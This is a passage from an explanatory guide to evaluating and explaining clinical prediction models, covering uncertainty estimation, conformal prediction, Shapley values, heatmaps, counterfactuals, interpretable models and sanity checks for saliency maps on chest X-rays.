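The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most evaluations use only the highest one from each stay, so their good AUCs also don't reflect what a nurse experiences. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated an untuned copy in three hospitals around Boston both by stay and hour by hour. By stay, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. Hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The study is a preprint, and the other two teams found hour-by-hour results well above 0.62 for their tuned versions.

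A hospital can reasonably use such a score to decide which patients a nurse should check first. But to weigh the benefit of early antibiotics against their harm, the hospital needs a probability, so it has to work out from its own records how often patients with each score develop sepsis.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a model gives a man and a woman each a 50% risk of a complication after surgery. Its training data included 1,000 patients much like the man, and 500 of them had the complication, so his estimate is well founded even though we don't know whether he will have the complication. Nobody in the data resembled the woman, who has a rare blood disorder, so her estimate is close to a guess. Researchers call uncertainty about the outcome aleatoric and uncertainty about the estimate epistemic.

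More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. If five of ten similar patients had a complication, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. With 500 of 1,000, the range narrows to 47–53%, but the man's outcome is as uncertain as before. If both patients had to decide immediately, the threshold rule would treat them alike, because 50% is the best estimate for each. If there is time, the woman probably has more to gain from another test or a specialist's opinion.

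A calibration plot can't show which kind of uncertainty lies behind an estimate. If half the patients in a group have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 80%, a model that gives them all 50% will look perfectly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues define strong calibration as the stated risk being right for every combination of inputs, and consider it unachievable in practice.

### Ensembles

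An ensemble is a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Developers train several models on the same task, starting each from different random numbers or giving each a different sample of the data. Each model then estimates the new patient's risk. The average becomes the risk estimate, and the spread indicates the epistemic uncertainty. For the man, five models might give 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%. For the woman, they might give 12%, 40%, 42%, 71% and 85%, which also average 50%.

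The spread of the models' predictions may not reflect the true uncertainty, because models trained on the same hospital's records can agree by all making the same mistake. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites comparisons in which such methods did not consistently beat the confidence of a single network.

### Conformal prediction

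Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee. It turns a model's probabilities into a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. In a simple version for photographs of skin, it works like this:

1. The developers choose a rate, say 90%, and set aside 99 photographs that the model has never seen and whose diagnoses they know.
2. They run the model on each photograph and write down the probability it gives to the correct diagnosis.
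3. They sort these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th as a cut-off. Suppose it is 15%.
4. For a new photograph, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new photograph 60% for a mole, 25% for melanoma and less than 15% for each other diagnosis, the output is "mole or melanoma". The guarantee assumes that the new photograph is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that it might just as well have been one of them. The probability the model gives to its correct diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order. In 90 of those places it is at or above the cut-off, so the list includes the correct diagnosis.

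This holds even for a bad model, but its lists are long. The 90% is an average over many possible sets of 99 photographs. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a clinic with an "unlucky" set may get much less.

The method helps little with yes-or-no questions, because the only useful lists are "yes", "no" and "yes or no". Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a system could meet a 90% guarantee by answering "yes or no" for 90% of patients and giving the wrong answer for the rest, which would make every definite answer wrong.

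The guarantee also fails when the new patients differ from the old ones. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics, then applied them to images from two others. The lists no longer contained the right answer at the promised rate. Recalibrating the networks restored that rate, but it required 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics.

### An average can hide a group

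Mehrtens and colleagues imagine a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients, the overall rate is 90.5% and the guarantee holds. In their own test on seven skin conditions, the lists included the right diagnosis more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma, which is more dangerous to miss.

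Small groups have too few cases for the obvious remedy, which is to calibrate separately for each group. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tried this on predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses, which are given as a range instead of a list. For one rare group, the range shrank to as little as a fifth of the reference width and missed the patients' actual results. Because a narrow range normally suggests a reliable prediction, these patients would have received the most misleading one. Wider ranges or longer lists are safer, but *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) notes that they give doctors less information and take more effort to use.

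Ordinary risk estimates can also be well calibrated for a whole hospital while being too high for men and too low for women, so researchers should draw a separate calibration plot for each group with enough patients.

### Handing the case to a person

When a model is too uncertain, it can abstain and leave the case to a person. In the usual method, selective classification, the model answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off. Developers choose a target accuracy and the small chance they will accept of missing it, then use labelled cases to find a cut-off that satisfies both. Some researchers instead accept the model's answer only when conformal prediction lists a single possibility. Mehrtens and colleagues call this a mistake, because the conformal guarantee applies to all the lists together, not to the single-answer lists on their own.

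Letting a model abstain on uncertain cases can raise its accuracy without reducing the total number of errors. Suppose a model reads 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. If the 200 least certain predictions include 60 of the errors and those images go to a specialist, the model's accuracy is 95% on the remaining 800, compared with 90% on all 1,000. A specialist who misreads 15% of the referred images adds 30 errors to the model's remaining 40, for a total of 70. If the specialist misreads 30% of them, the total is still 100, even though the clinic has paid for 200 extra readings.

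Abstention also means a longer wait for patients whose images go to the specialist. If the model abstains most often on groups that were rare in its training data, patients in those groups are delayed most often. A model can also assign high confidence to a kind of case that was absent from its training data, and then it doesn't abstain.

### Calibrate first, then explain

The list beside Anna's estimate showed how much each input contributed to her 4.7%. Suppose the clinic's model estimates everyone's risk at twice its real value. Anna's real risk is then about 2.4%, in the low band, but the list still adds up to 4.7% and every line still makes medical sense. The list may even accurately describe how the model reached its number. Her doctor would have plausible reasons to discuss a statin with a patient whose risk doesn't call for one, and would probably argue for it more confidently than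 with the number alone.

A clinic should therefore check the model's calibration on its own patients, and correct it if necessary, before showing anyone the reasons for a risk estimate. Developers may want the reasons earlier, because they can help find the cause of poor calibration. For example, if blood pressure raises almost every estimate at one clinic, the clinic's monitor may be reading too high. After a correction, developers also have to recalculate each factor's contribution, because the old contributions add up to the old risk.

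## How the reasons for a risk estimate are computed

The usual way to compute a list like Anna's comes from game theory. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide money that several players have earned together. Explanation software treats a patient's inputs as the players and the gap between the patient's risk and the average risk as the money.

A model might estimate risk from age and blood pressure, for a patient in whom both are high. The average risk is 4%. With high age alone it would be 8%, with high blood pressure alone 6%, and with both it is 14%. The patient's risk is 10 percentage points above average, but each input's share of those points depends on which one the software adds first.

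| Order | Points for age | Points for blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then blood pressure | 8 − 4 = 4 | 14 − 8 = 6 |
| Blood pressure, then age | 14 − 6 = 8 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

Shapley's method averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added, so age gets 6 points and blood pressure gets 4. Alone, age adds 4 points and blood pressure adds 2. The other 4 points appear only when both are high, and the method splits them equally.

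For any number of inputs *n*, the share of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is a group of inputs other than *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is the risk when only the inputs in *S* are known. The sum runs over every possible *S*, including the empty group. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to the risk when it joins them. For age, *S* is either empty or contains blood pressure, and each case has a weight of ½, so the share is ½ × (8 − 4) + ½ × (14 − 6) = 6.

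Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total. Inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares. An input that never contributes gets nothing. If a model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several existing explanation methods together under this rule and called the result SHAP.

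The number of groups doubles with each extra input, so 20 inputs form more than a million groups. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider an exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs. Software therefore estimates the shares from a sample of the orders or groups. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP method finds exact shares quickly.

Shapley values can explain why the risk is 14% and not 4%, but only if the software applies them to the probability. Software often divides up the raw score instead, which in the example would give age 0.84 and blood pressure 0.53, in log-odds. A doctor can't read these as percentage points, because adding 0.84 raises a risk of 4% to about 9%, but a risk of 40% to about 61%.

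### The comparison group and correlated inputs

Suppose the software compares the same patient with people of average age who also have high blood pressure and a risk of 6%. Age now explains the whole rise to 14%, so it gets 8 points and blood pressure gets none. Both lists are correct, but a doctor who sees a zero beside blood pressure might conclude that treating it is pointless. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tables of data rarely have a neutral point of comparison, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. Zero is not a neutral value for blood pressure, for instance, because no living patient has that reading.

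Correlated inputs cause a different problem. To leave out blood pressure, software has to replace it with other values. It can draw them from all patients, which is the interventional method, or only from patients of the same age, which is the conditional method. Suppose half of all patients are old, and 75% of the old and 25% of the young have high blood pressure. Suppose also that a model ignores age and gives a risk of 10% to everyone with high blood pressure and 2% to everyone else, so the average is 6%.

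For an old patient with high blood pressure, the interventional method gives all 4 points to blood pressure. Under the conditional method, knowing only the patient's age raises the expected risk to 8%, because most old patients have high blood pressure. Age therefore gets 1 point and blood pressure gets 3, even though the model never uses age.

The conditional method can also credit unused inputs when the data are real. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a simple diabetes model that used only three of its ten inputs, and the method gave credit to the other seven as well. They point out that an auditor could wrongly conclude from this that a model relies on a forbidden input. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the interventional method guarantees zero credit for an input that has no effect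 on the output.

The interventional method can combine inputs that no real patient would have, such as a weight of 120 kg and a waist of 60 cm, and the model's output for such a combination is little more than a guess. The conditional method avoids this, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that software usually has to estimate how the inputs vary together, which adds error. The interventional method is probably better for a developer looking for faults in a model, because it shows what the model responds to. Either way, the list of reasons should come with its method and comparison group, because "SHAP" can refer to either method.

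LIME, another common attribution method, makes many altered copies of a patient's data, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most similar copies the most weight. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME can explain a risk estimate, but the explanation depends on what counts as similar, and the contributions may not add up to the estimate. The output is also easy to misread: *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that the obvious way of reading it reversed every sign, so that inputs that raised the risk appeared to lower it.

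### Heatmaps

A list of contributions from 50,000 pixels would be useless, which is why image models come with heatmaps instead. Different methods colour different things.

The simplest method colours each pixel by its gradient, which is how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This takes one backward pass through the network. The method fails when the output has levelled off. For example, if a tumour is so obvious that the model's estimate is already 99%, small changes to its pixels barely change the estimate, and the tumour may stay uncoloured.

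Integrated gradients address this by starting from a reference image, often a black one, and gradually turning it into the real image. The software adds up the gradients along the way, typically in 20 to 300 steps. The pixels' contributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. But a pixel that is black in both images gets a contribution of exactly zero, which is a serious flaw when the finding is a dark area, such as the air around a collapsed lung on an X-ray.

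Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods in radiology, works with regions instead of pixels. A late layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, each showing where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a chosen label responds to each grid on average. It then adds the grids together, weighted by these averages, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image. In a common design the grid is 7 by 7, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to outline a small lesion. Setting negative totals to zero also removes any region that counted against the label.

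Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. If covering a patch lowers the risk from 14% to 9%, that patch gets 5 points. The method doesn't require access to the inside of the model, but the model has to be run again for every patch. Occlusion can also miss features that occur twice. If either of two lesions is enough for a high estimate, covering only one of them changes nothing, so neither gets any points.

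Attention maps come from transformers, a type of network that divides an image into patches and calculates weights for how much information each patch should take from the others. The software combines these weights across layers and colours the patches with the highest totals. Some models that estimate heart risk from retinal photographs come with these maps. Obtaining the weights takes little extra computation because the network has already calculated them, but they don't show whether a patch raised or lowered the estimated risk. Sarpong and Commey also cite research in which very different attention weights led to nearly the same prediction.

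Even a good saliency map shows only which parts of an image affected the model's output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog that look almost identical, although one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other is for "transverse flute".

Grad-CAM and attention maps can at most explain why a model assigned a label. Occlusion and integrated gradients can show how many percentage points parts of an image contribute to the risk estimate, but only compared with a covered or blank image. This does little to help a doctor understand why a patient's risk is 14% when the average is 4%.

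### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the smallest change to a patient's inputs that would bring the output to a target:

minimise distance(*x*, *x*′), subject to risk(*x*′) ≤ target and *x*′ being possible

Here *x* is the real patient and *x*′ the altered one. Suppose a 62-year-old smoker with a systolic pressure of 160 has a risk of 14%, and the target is 10%. Without the last condition, the search might return the same man at 55. Developers therefore have to specify which inputs are fixed, which can change in only one direction and which must change together. For instance, education can only increase, and a change in weight must also change body mass index.

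The "smallest" change also needs a definition, because 15 points of blood pressure and giving up smoking have no common unit. Developers often divide each change by how much that input normally varies between patients. This makes the changes comparable, but it doesn't measure how hard they are for the patient. Different definitions give different answers, so it is better to offer several options. The search may run the model thousands of times, although each run is usually fast.

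Most counterfactuals explain a label. If the threshold is 7.5% and a patient's risk is 8%, the search for a counterfactual may stop at a blood pressure three points lower, where the risk is 7.4%. That changes the label even though the risk has hardly fallen. A counterfactual explains a risk only if it includes the new risk. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Reducing chol by 40 mg/dL would reduce predicted risk", which would be true whether the risk fell to 13.9% or to 7%.

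For images, a second model generates the altered version. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes a high-risk mammogram shown beside a version with a smaller or smoother lesion, which the first model would classify as low-risk. The generator may also change something less noticeable, such as the density of the surrounding tissue, and the radiologist may then attribute the whole difference in risk to the lesion.

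### Similar cases and named features

A model can also estimate risk by finding similar past patients. If 7 of the 50 patients most like this one had a heart attack, the estimate is 14%, and the 50 records are the explanation. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares this to the way doctors and lawyers check a decision against earlier cases. A doctor can see from the records where the 14% came from, but not how much of it is due to age. The estimate also depends heavily on how similarity is defined, and with only 50 patients the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 27%.

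The cases shown with an estimate may not have influenced it, because some software retrieves similar patients only after a different model has calculated the risk. Showing only one or two cases is worse, because a single memorable death can seem more important than 43 uneventful records.

Prototype models apply the same idea to images. During training they learn typical image regions for each label, then classify a new image by how closely its regions resemble these prototypes. The explanation might be that a certain spot resembles a prototype associated with cancer. The network computes this resemblance from its internal numerical representation of each region, so a radiologist may not see any likeness.

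Concept methods use features that specialists already have names for, such as "vessel narrowing". The best-known is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors:

1. Specialists collect images with narrowed vessels and a comparison set without them.
2. The software runs both sets through the network and records its internal numbers.
3. It finds the direction in those numbers that best separates the two sets.
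4. For each image with a given label, it checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for the label.

If the score rises for 80 of 100 "high risk" images, the result is 80%. This percentage describes the label in general, not one patient's risk, and a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. The method can also pick up the wrong concept. If most of the images with narrowed vessels came from one camera, the direction may represent the camera instead of the narrowing.

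Developers can get closer to explaining a risk by building a model that first scores each named feature, such as vessel narrowing, and then calculates the risk from those scores alone. A doctor can then see how much the narrowing added to the risk and check whether the vessels are narrow.

### Models that people can read

The simplest interpretable model is a points table. A made-up table might give 2 points for being 60 or older, 2 for smoking and 1 for high blood pressure, with totals of 2 and 4 corresponding to risks of 5% and 14%. A 65-year-old smoker with normal blood pressure gets 4 points, and anyone can see that 2 of them come from smoking. The table is coarse, since a patient gains 2 points on the day they turn 60.

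Additive models replace the points with curves:

score = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(blood pressure) + …

The logistic function then turns the score into a probability. Each curve shows how the score changes across the full range of one input, so doctors can spot suspicious patterns, as they did with a pneumonia model in which asthma seemed to lower the risk of death. The explainable boosting machine, a version from Microsoft Research, builds its curves from many small decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that the inputs' contributions to each patient's score are exact, because the model adds them to calculate its output. These contributions explain the risk, but they are in log-odds and need converting into percentages.

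A purely additive model can't represent every combined effect of its inputs. Suppose patients with neither high age nor high blood pressure have a risk of 4%, those with high age alone 8% and those with high blood pressure alone 6%. Adding the two effects in log-odds gives 11.8% for a patient with both. If the real figure is 14%, the model needs an extra term for the combination. Explainable boosting machines can include such terms for pairs of inputs, which the software shows as coloured grids instead of curves.

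### The dispute over interpretable models

Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining models that nobody can interpret. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation that always matched its model could replace it, so any real explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, a doctor can't tell whether the current patient is among the other 10%. This is a strong objection to methods like LIME, which approximate a model with a simpler one. Exact Shapley values are not approximations in that sense, but they don't show how much of a score comes from features in combination. For example, "age 6, blood pressure 4" doesn't show that 4 of the 10 points came from the combination of age and blood pressure.

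Rudin's other arguments are practical. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 inputs. If staff get 1% of the entries wrong, nearly three-quarters of forms will contain at least one mistake. The program also ignores how serious the current charge is. If the model were readable, a judge could see this omission immediately and allow for it. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS does.

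She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting those errors helped more than changing the algorithm.

Recent evidence mostly supports her view on tabular data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models at identifying people who had already had a heart attack, using data from 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. The explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.843, and the best model had 0.844. Removing two inputs that often follow from heart disease, an earlier heart diagnosis and a chest scan, lowered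 every model's AUC by about 0.05, fifty times the difference between those two models. But survey answers are fairly simple data, and a more complex model might do better at predicting future heart attacks.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found a larger gap, with an AUC of 0.917 for the unreadable model and 0.900 for an additive one. The unreadable model therefore ranked about 17 more pairs correctly in every 1,000. The paper concludes that an accurate model with post-hoc explanations can be the better choice. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models fall furthest behind when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, but remain competitive on small tables.

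Developers can close part of the gap by making the model more complicated. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) lets an input's curve change with another input, so blood pressure could have different curves for young and old people. In classification tasks, this closed a median of 31% of the gap between additive models and XGBoost, a popular tree-based model. On bicycle rental data, allowing more conditions closed 85% of the gap instead of 62%, but roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader would have to follow.

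Another objection is that a readable model may be readable only in principle. Rizzo et al. (2025) reject a sharp division between readable and unreadable models, and argue that readability depends on how much a particular person can follow. The heart attack model had 37 inputs, and few doctors would study 37 curves. The effects of its inputs were also hard to separate. With the same threshold for everyone, the share of heart attacks it detected was on average 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other inputs contained much of the same information. A further adjustment reduced the gap to 1.0 points, but setting separate thresholds for men and women did about as well and also worked for XGBoost.

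Images, and sequences such as heart tracings or DNA, are the hardest cases for Rudin's position. A single pixel has no medical meaning, so a curve for each one would explain nothing. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage in computer vision but argues that developers can build some interpretability into them, as prototype models attempt to do.

For a table of clinical measurements, it makes sense to build an additive model first and see how much a more complex one improves on it. Net benefit at the clinic's own thresholds can help show whether the improvement is worthwhile, which the difference in AUC can't establish. If the two models lead to nearly the same treatment decisions, there is little reason to choose the complex one, since people can't interpret it.

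### Written rationales from language models

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and software picks one of the more likely ones. If a doctor enters a patient's record and a risk of 14% and asks for the reasons, the model writes text that fits the record and the number. The reasons usually sound sensible because the model was trained on a lot of medical writing.

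A written rationale differs in kind from a computed attribution, and it doesn't by itself explain how the model arrived at the risk or label it mentions. A formula defines a Shapley value, so two teams with the same model, patient, method and comparison group should get the same number, and anyone can check that the contributions add up to 10 points. No such formula links "mainly because of her age" to 14%. Asking again may produce different reasons, and the same rationale might appear beside a risk of 4%.

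The reasons a model writes can affect its risk estimate only if they come before the number, because the model then calculates the number from text that includes them. Even then, something in the record that the reasons don't mention may have affected the number more.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recommends judging written rationales separately on clinical usefulness, factual accuracy, grounding in the patient's data and faithfulness to the prediction process. For example, the sentence "Her father's early heart attack raises her risk" is medically reasonable, but it is ungrounded if the record doesn't mention her father, and unfaithful if the estimate would have been the same without that information.

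A safer use of a language model is to put an existing attribution into words. Given the list from the two-input example, the model might write that age added 6 percentage points and blood pressure added 4. The clinic can check that sentence against the list automatically, but any error in the list will carry over into the sentence.

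## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Doctors tend to judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the place where they would have looked, which only tests whether it is plausible. Testing whether it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network relied on, is harder because people can't read that directly from the network, which is why they need the heatmap.

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary set of X-rays to show that an explanation can mark the right part of an image without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Every image with a fracture carries the letter "R", a marker for the patient's right side, and every image without one carries an "L". A network trained on these images learns to use the letters and ignore the bones. One explanation method correctly colours the letter, while another colours bits of bone at random.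 The random method would score higher on how often it marks the fracture, because it sometimes hits one by chance, and a radiologist would probably prefer it too.

Because there is no known correct explanation to compare against, researchers change the model, the image or the training data in a way that should change a faithful explanation, then check whether the explanation changes.

### Randomising the model

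The best-known test comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It works like this:

1. Compute the heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer, the numbers that training has set, with random ones, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until nothing the network learned is left.
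4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

Replacing a trained network's weights with random ones erases what it learned about birds or tumours. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't have shown what the network had learned.

Heatmaps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap throughout, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. These nearly unchanged heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so the fault is easy to miss by eye.

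With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after several layers had been given random weights, because the method multiplies each pixel's gradients by the pixel's difference from the reference image, which leaves traces of the picture in the result. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, lost almost all relation to the original signs as soon as the top layers changed. Software that displays only how strongly each pixel counted would not show this change.

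Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. Gradients and Grad-CAM again gave different heatmaps from those for a network trained on the correct labels, while guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label. The medical equivalent would be to train a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and get the same explanations as with the real diagnoses.

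Passing these tests proves little, however. A program that coloured random pixels would pass, because its heatmap would change every time.

### Deleting what the explanation marks

A deletion test checks whether the marked inputs matter to the output. Suppose a model estimates a risk of 14% and a heatmap marks the pixels behind that estimate. Software covers the most strongly coloured tenth of the image and runs the model again, and the estimate falls to 6%. Covering a random tenth gives 13%, so the marked pixels matter to this model. In the full version, the software removes pixels a few at a time, starting with the most strongly coloured, and records how quickly the estimate falls. An insertion test does the reverse, restoring the marked pixels to a blank or blurred image.

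An X-ray with a black square on it resembles nothing in the training data, so the estimate in this test may fall just because the image is strange. Blurring the pixels instead of blacking them out reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The test also unfairly favors occlusion maps, because the software makes them by covering patches.

The same test works on a list of contributions, but it can't check their exact sizes. In the earlier example with two inputs, age had a Shapley value of 6 points. Replacing the patient's high age with an average one lowers the risk from 14% to 6%. The list is correct, but the risk falls by 8 points rather than 6 because the extra risk from the combination disappears as well.

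### Small changes and second opinions

To test whether an explanation is stable, researchers brighten an image slightly or shift it by a few pixels. If the risk stays at 14% but the coloured region moves from the lung to the shoulder, a doctor has no good reason to believe either heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues cite two research teams that deliberately manipulated explanations. But a stable explanation can still fail to reflect the model, since an edge detector produces very stable outlines without using the model at all. An explanation that changes may also be faithful, because the network may have calculated the same 14% differently for the altered image.

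Another check is to compare several explanation methods on the same image. Some disagreement is normal, because Grad-CAM follows gradients while LIME hides regions. If one method marks a mass in the lung and another marks the edge of the image, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises radiologists to raise the discrepancy with the vendor or the hospital's informatics team rather than pick the explanation that fits their own view. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation reflects the model, since guided backpropagation agrees rather well with an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

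### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can test a heatmap against a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training images. They add a small letter to every image that shows disease, train a network, and confirm that its output changes when they add or remove the letter. A faithful heatmap should then mark the letter. For comparison, they train a second network on images without the letter. Its heatmaps should not mark a letter that they add later.

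This is the most direct of the tests, but the researchers know where to look, which a doctor or auditor usually doesn't. Some shortcuts also affect the whole image rather than one part of it, such as slightly higher contrast from one manufacturer's scanners. Wienholt and colleagues say their own heatmaps look much the same all over in such cases and can't identify the cause.

### The chest X-ray studies

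In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) brought several tests to medicine. They tested eight heatmap methods on 10,675 chest X-rays from a collection on collapsed lungs and 14,863 from one on pneumonia. A method passed the randomisation test if its heatmap from a fully randomised network was less similar to the original heatmap than the heatmaps of two different, randomly chosen images usually are to each other.

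| Method | Adebayo and colleagues, everyday images | Arun and colleagues, collapsed lung | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

Only Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test in every case. The contradictory results for guided backpropagation may be partly due to the pass mark. Chest X-rays look rather alike, so two patients' heatmaps may already be similar, which makes the pass mark easier to meet. A vendor's statement that its method "passed the randomisation test" therefore means little unless the vendor also states which images and pass mark it used.

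Arun and colleagues also measured how well the heatmaps matched the areas of disease that experts had marked, on a scale where 1 is perfect. XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but colours whole regions, scored highest of the eight methods, with 0.22 for collapsed lungs and 0.52 for pneumonia. But XRAI, like integrated gradients, failed the randomisation test on both collections, so the evidence that its heatmaps were faithful to the model was among the weakest, even though they were the most plausible. On the pneumonia images, heatmaps from two smoothed methods matched the marked areas better when the network's weights were random than when it was trained.

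For comparison, the researchers averaged all the marked areas in their training and validation images and used that one blurry shape for every patient. It scored 0.14 for collapsed lungs and 0.47 for pneumonia, and only XRAI scored significantly better. Networks trained to locate disease scored 0.40 and 0.60. A hospital that wants to know where the disease is would probably do better to buy one of these networks than to rely on a heatmap.

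Arun and colleagues tested the stability of heatmaps by training the same type of network twice from different random starting points. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the two networks' heatmaps for collapsed lungs scored between 0.18 and 0.64, depending on the heatmap method, compared with 0.98 for two networks trained to outline the collapsed lung. A hospital could see different explanations after a routine update. Both sets of heatmaps could still be accurate, because the two networks may have relied on different parts of the image.

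Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew outlines for comparison. The hit rate, one of the measures, is how often the brightest point of the heatmap, or the single point a radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind when the abnormality was small, had a complicated shape or appeared in several places. It did better when the model was more confident.

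The most striking case in Saporta and colleagues' preprint was medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The model detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest point was on the device in only 36% of images, compared with 93% for the radiologists. The team couldn't tell whether the heatmap had failed to show what the model used or the model had used something other than the device. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* quotes their conclusion that such maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

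### Newer methods

Wienholt and colleagues avoid part of the problem by building the heatmap into the model. MedicalPatchNet cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately with the same network and averages the scores. The heatmap shows these scores, so each square's colour depends only on what is inside it. On the ten findings from Saporta's study, the model had an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network of the same type.

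Its hit rate was 49%, compared with 38% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 81% for the radiologists. Even a heatmap that is faithful by design puts its brightest point outside the disease about half the time, which suggests that a low hit rate is weak evidence that a heatmap is unfaithful. For example, a radiologist marks an enlarged heart by pointing to the heart, but a network may detect the enlargement from the heart's edges alone.

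The design can't combine clues from distant parts of an image, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs, and it doesn't show what the network detected within a square. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies a similar idea to transformers. Randomising that model's weights changed its heatmaps greatly, as expected if the heatmaps reflect the model.

Many researchers still treat plausible heatmaps as proof. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics*, from December 2025, calls its Grad-CAM maps "compelling evidence" that the model had learned real signs of disease. The maps' average overlap with the experts' outlines was 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, published two months later, reports an overlap of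 0.72. Its maps are far more plausible, but overlap can't show whether the model relied on the coloured tissue. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a review of radiology research from 2016 to 2021 in which 179 studies used explanations and only one formally measured their quality.

### Written rationales

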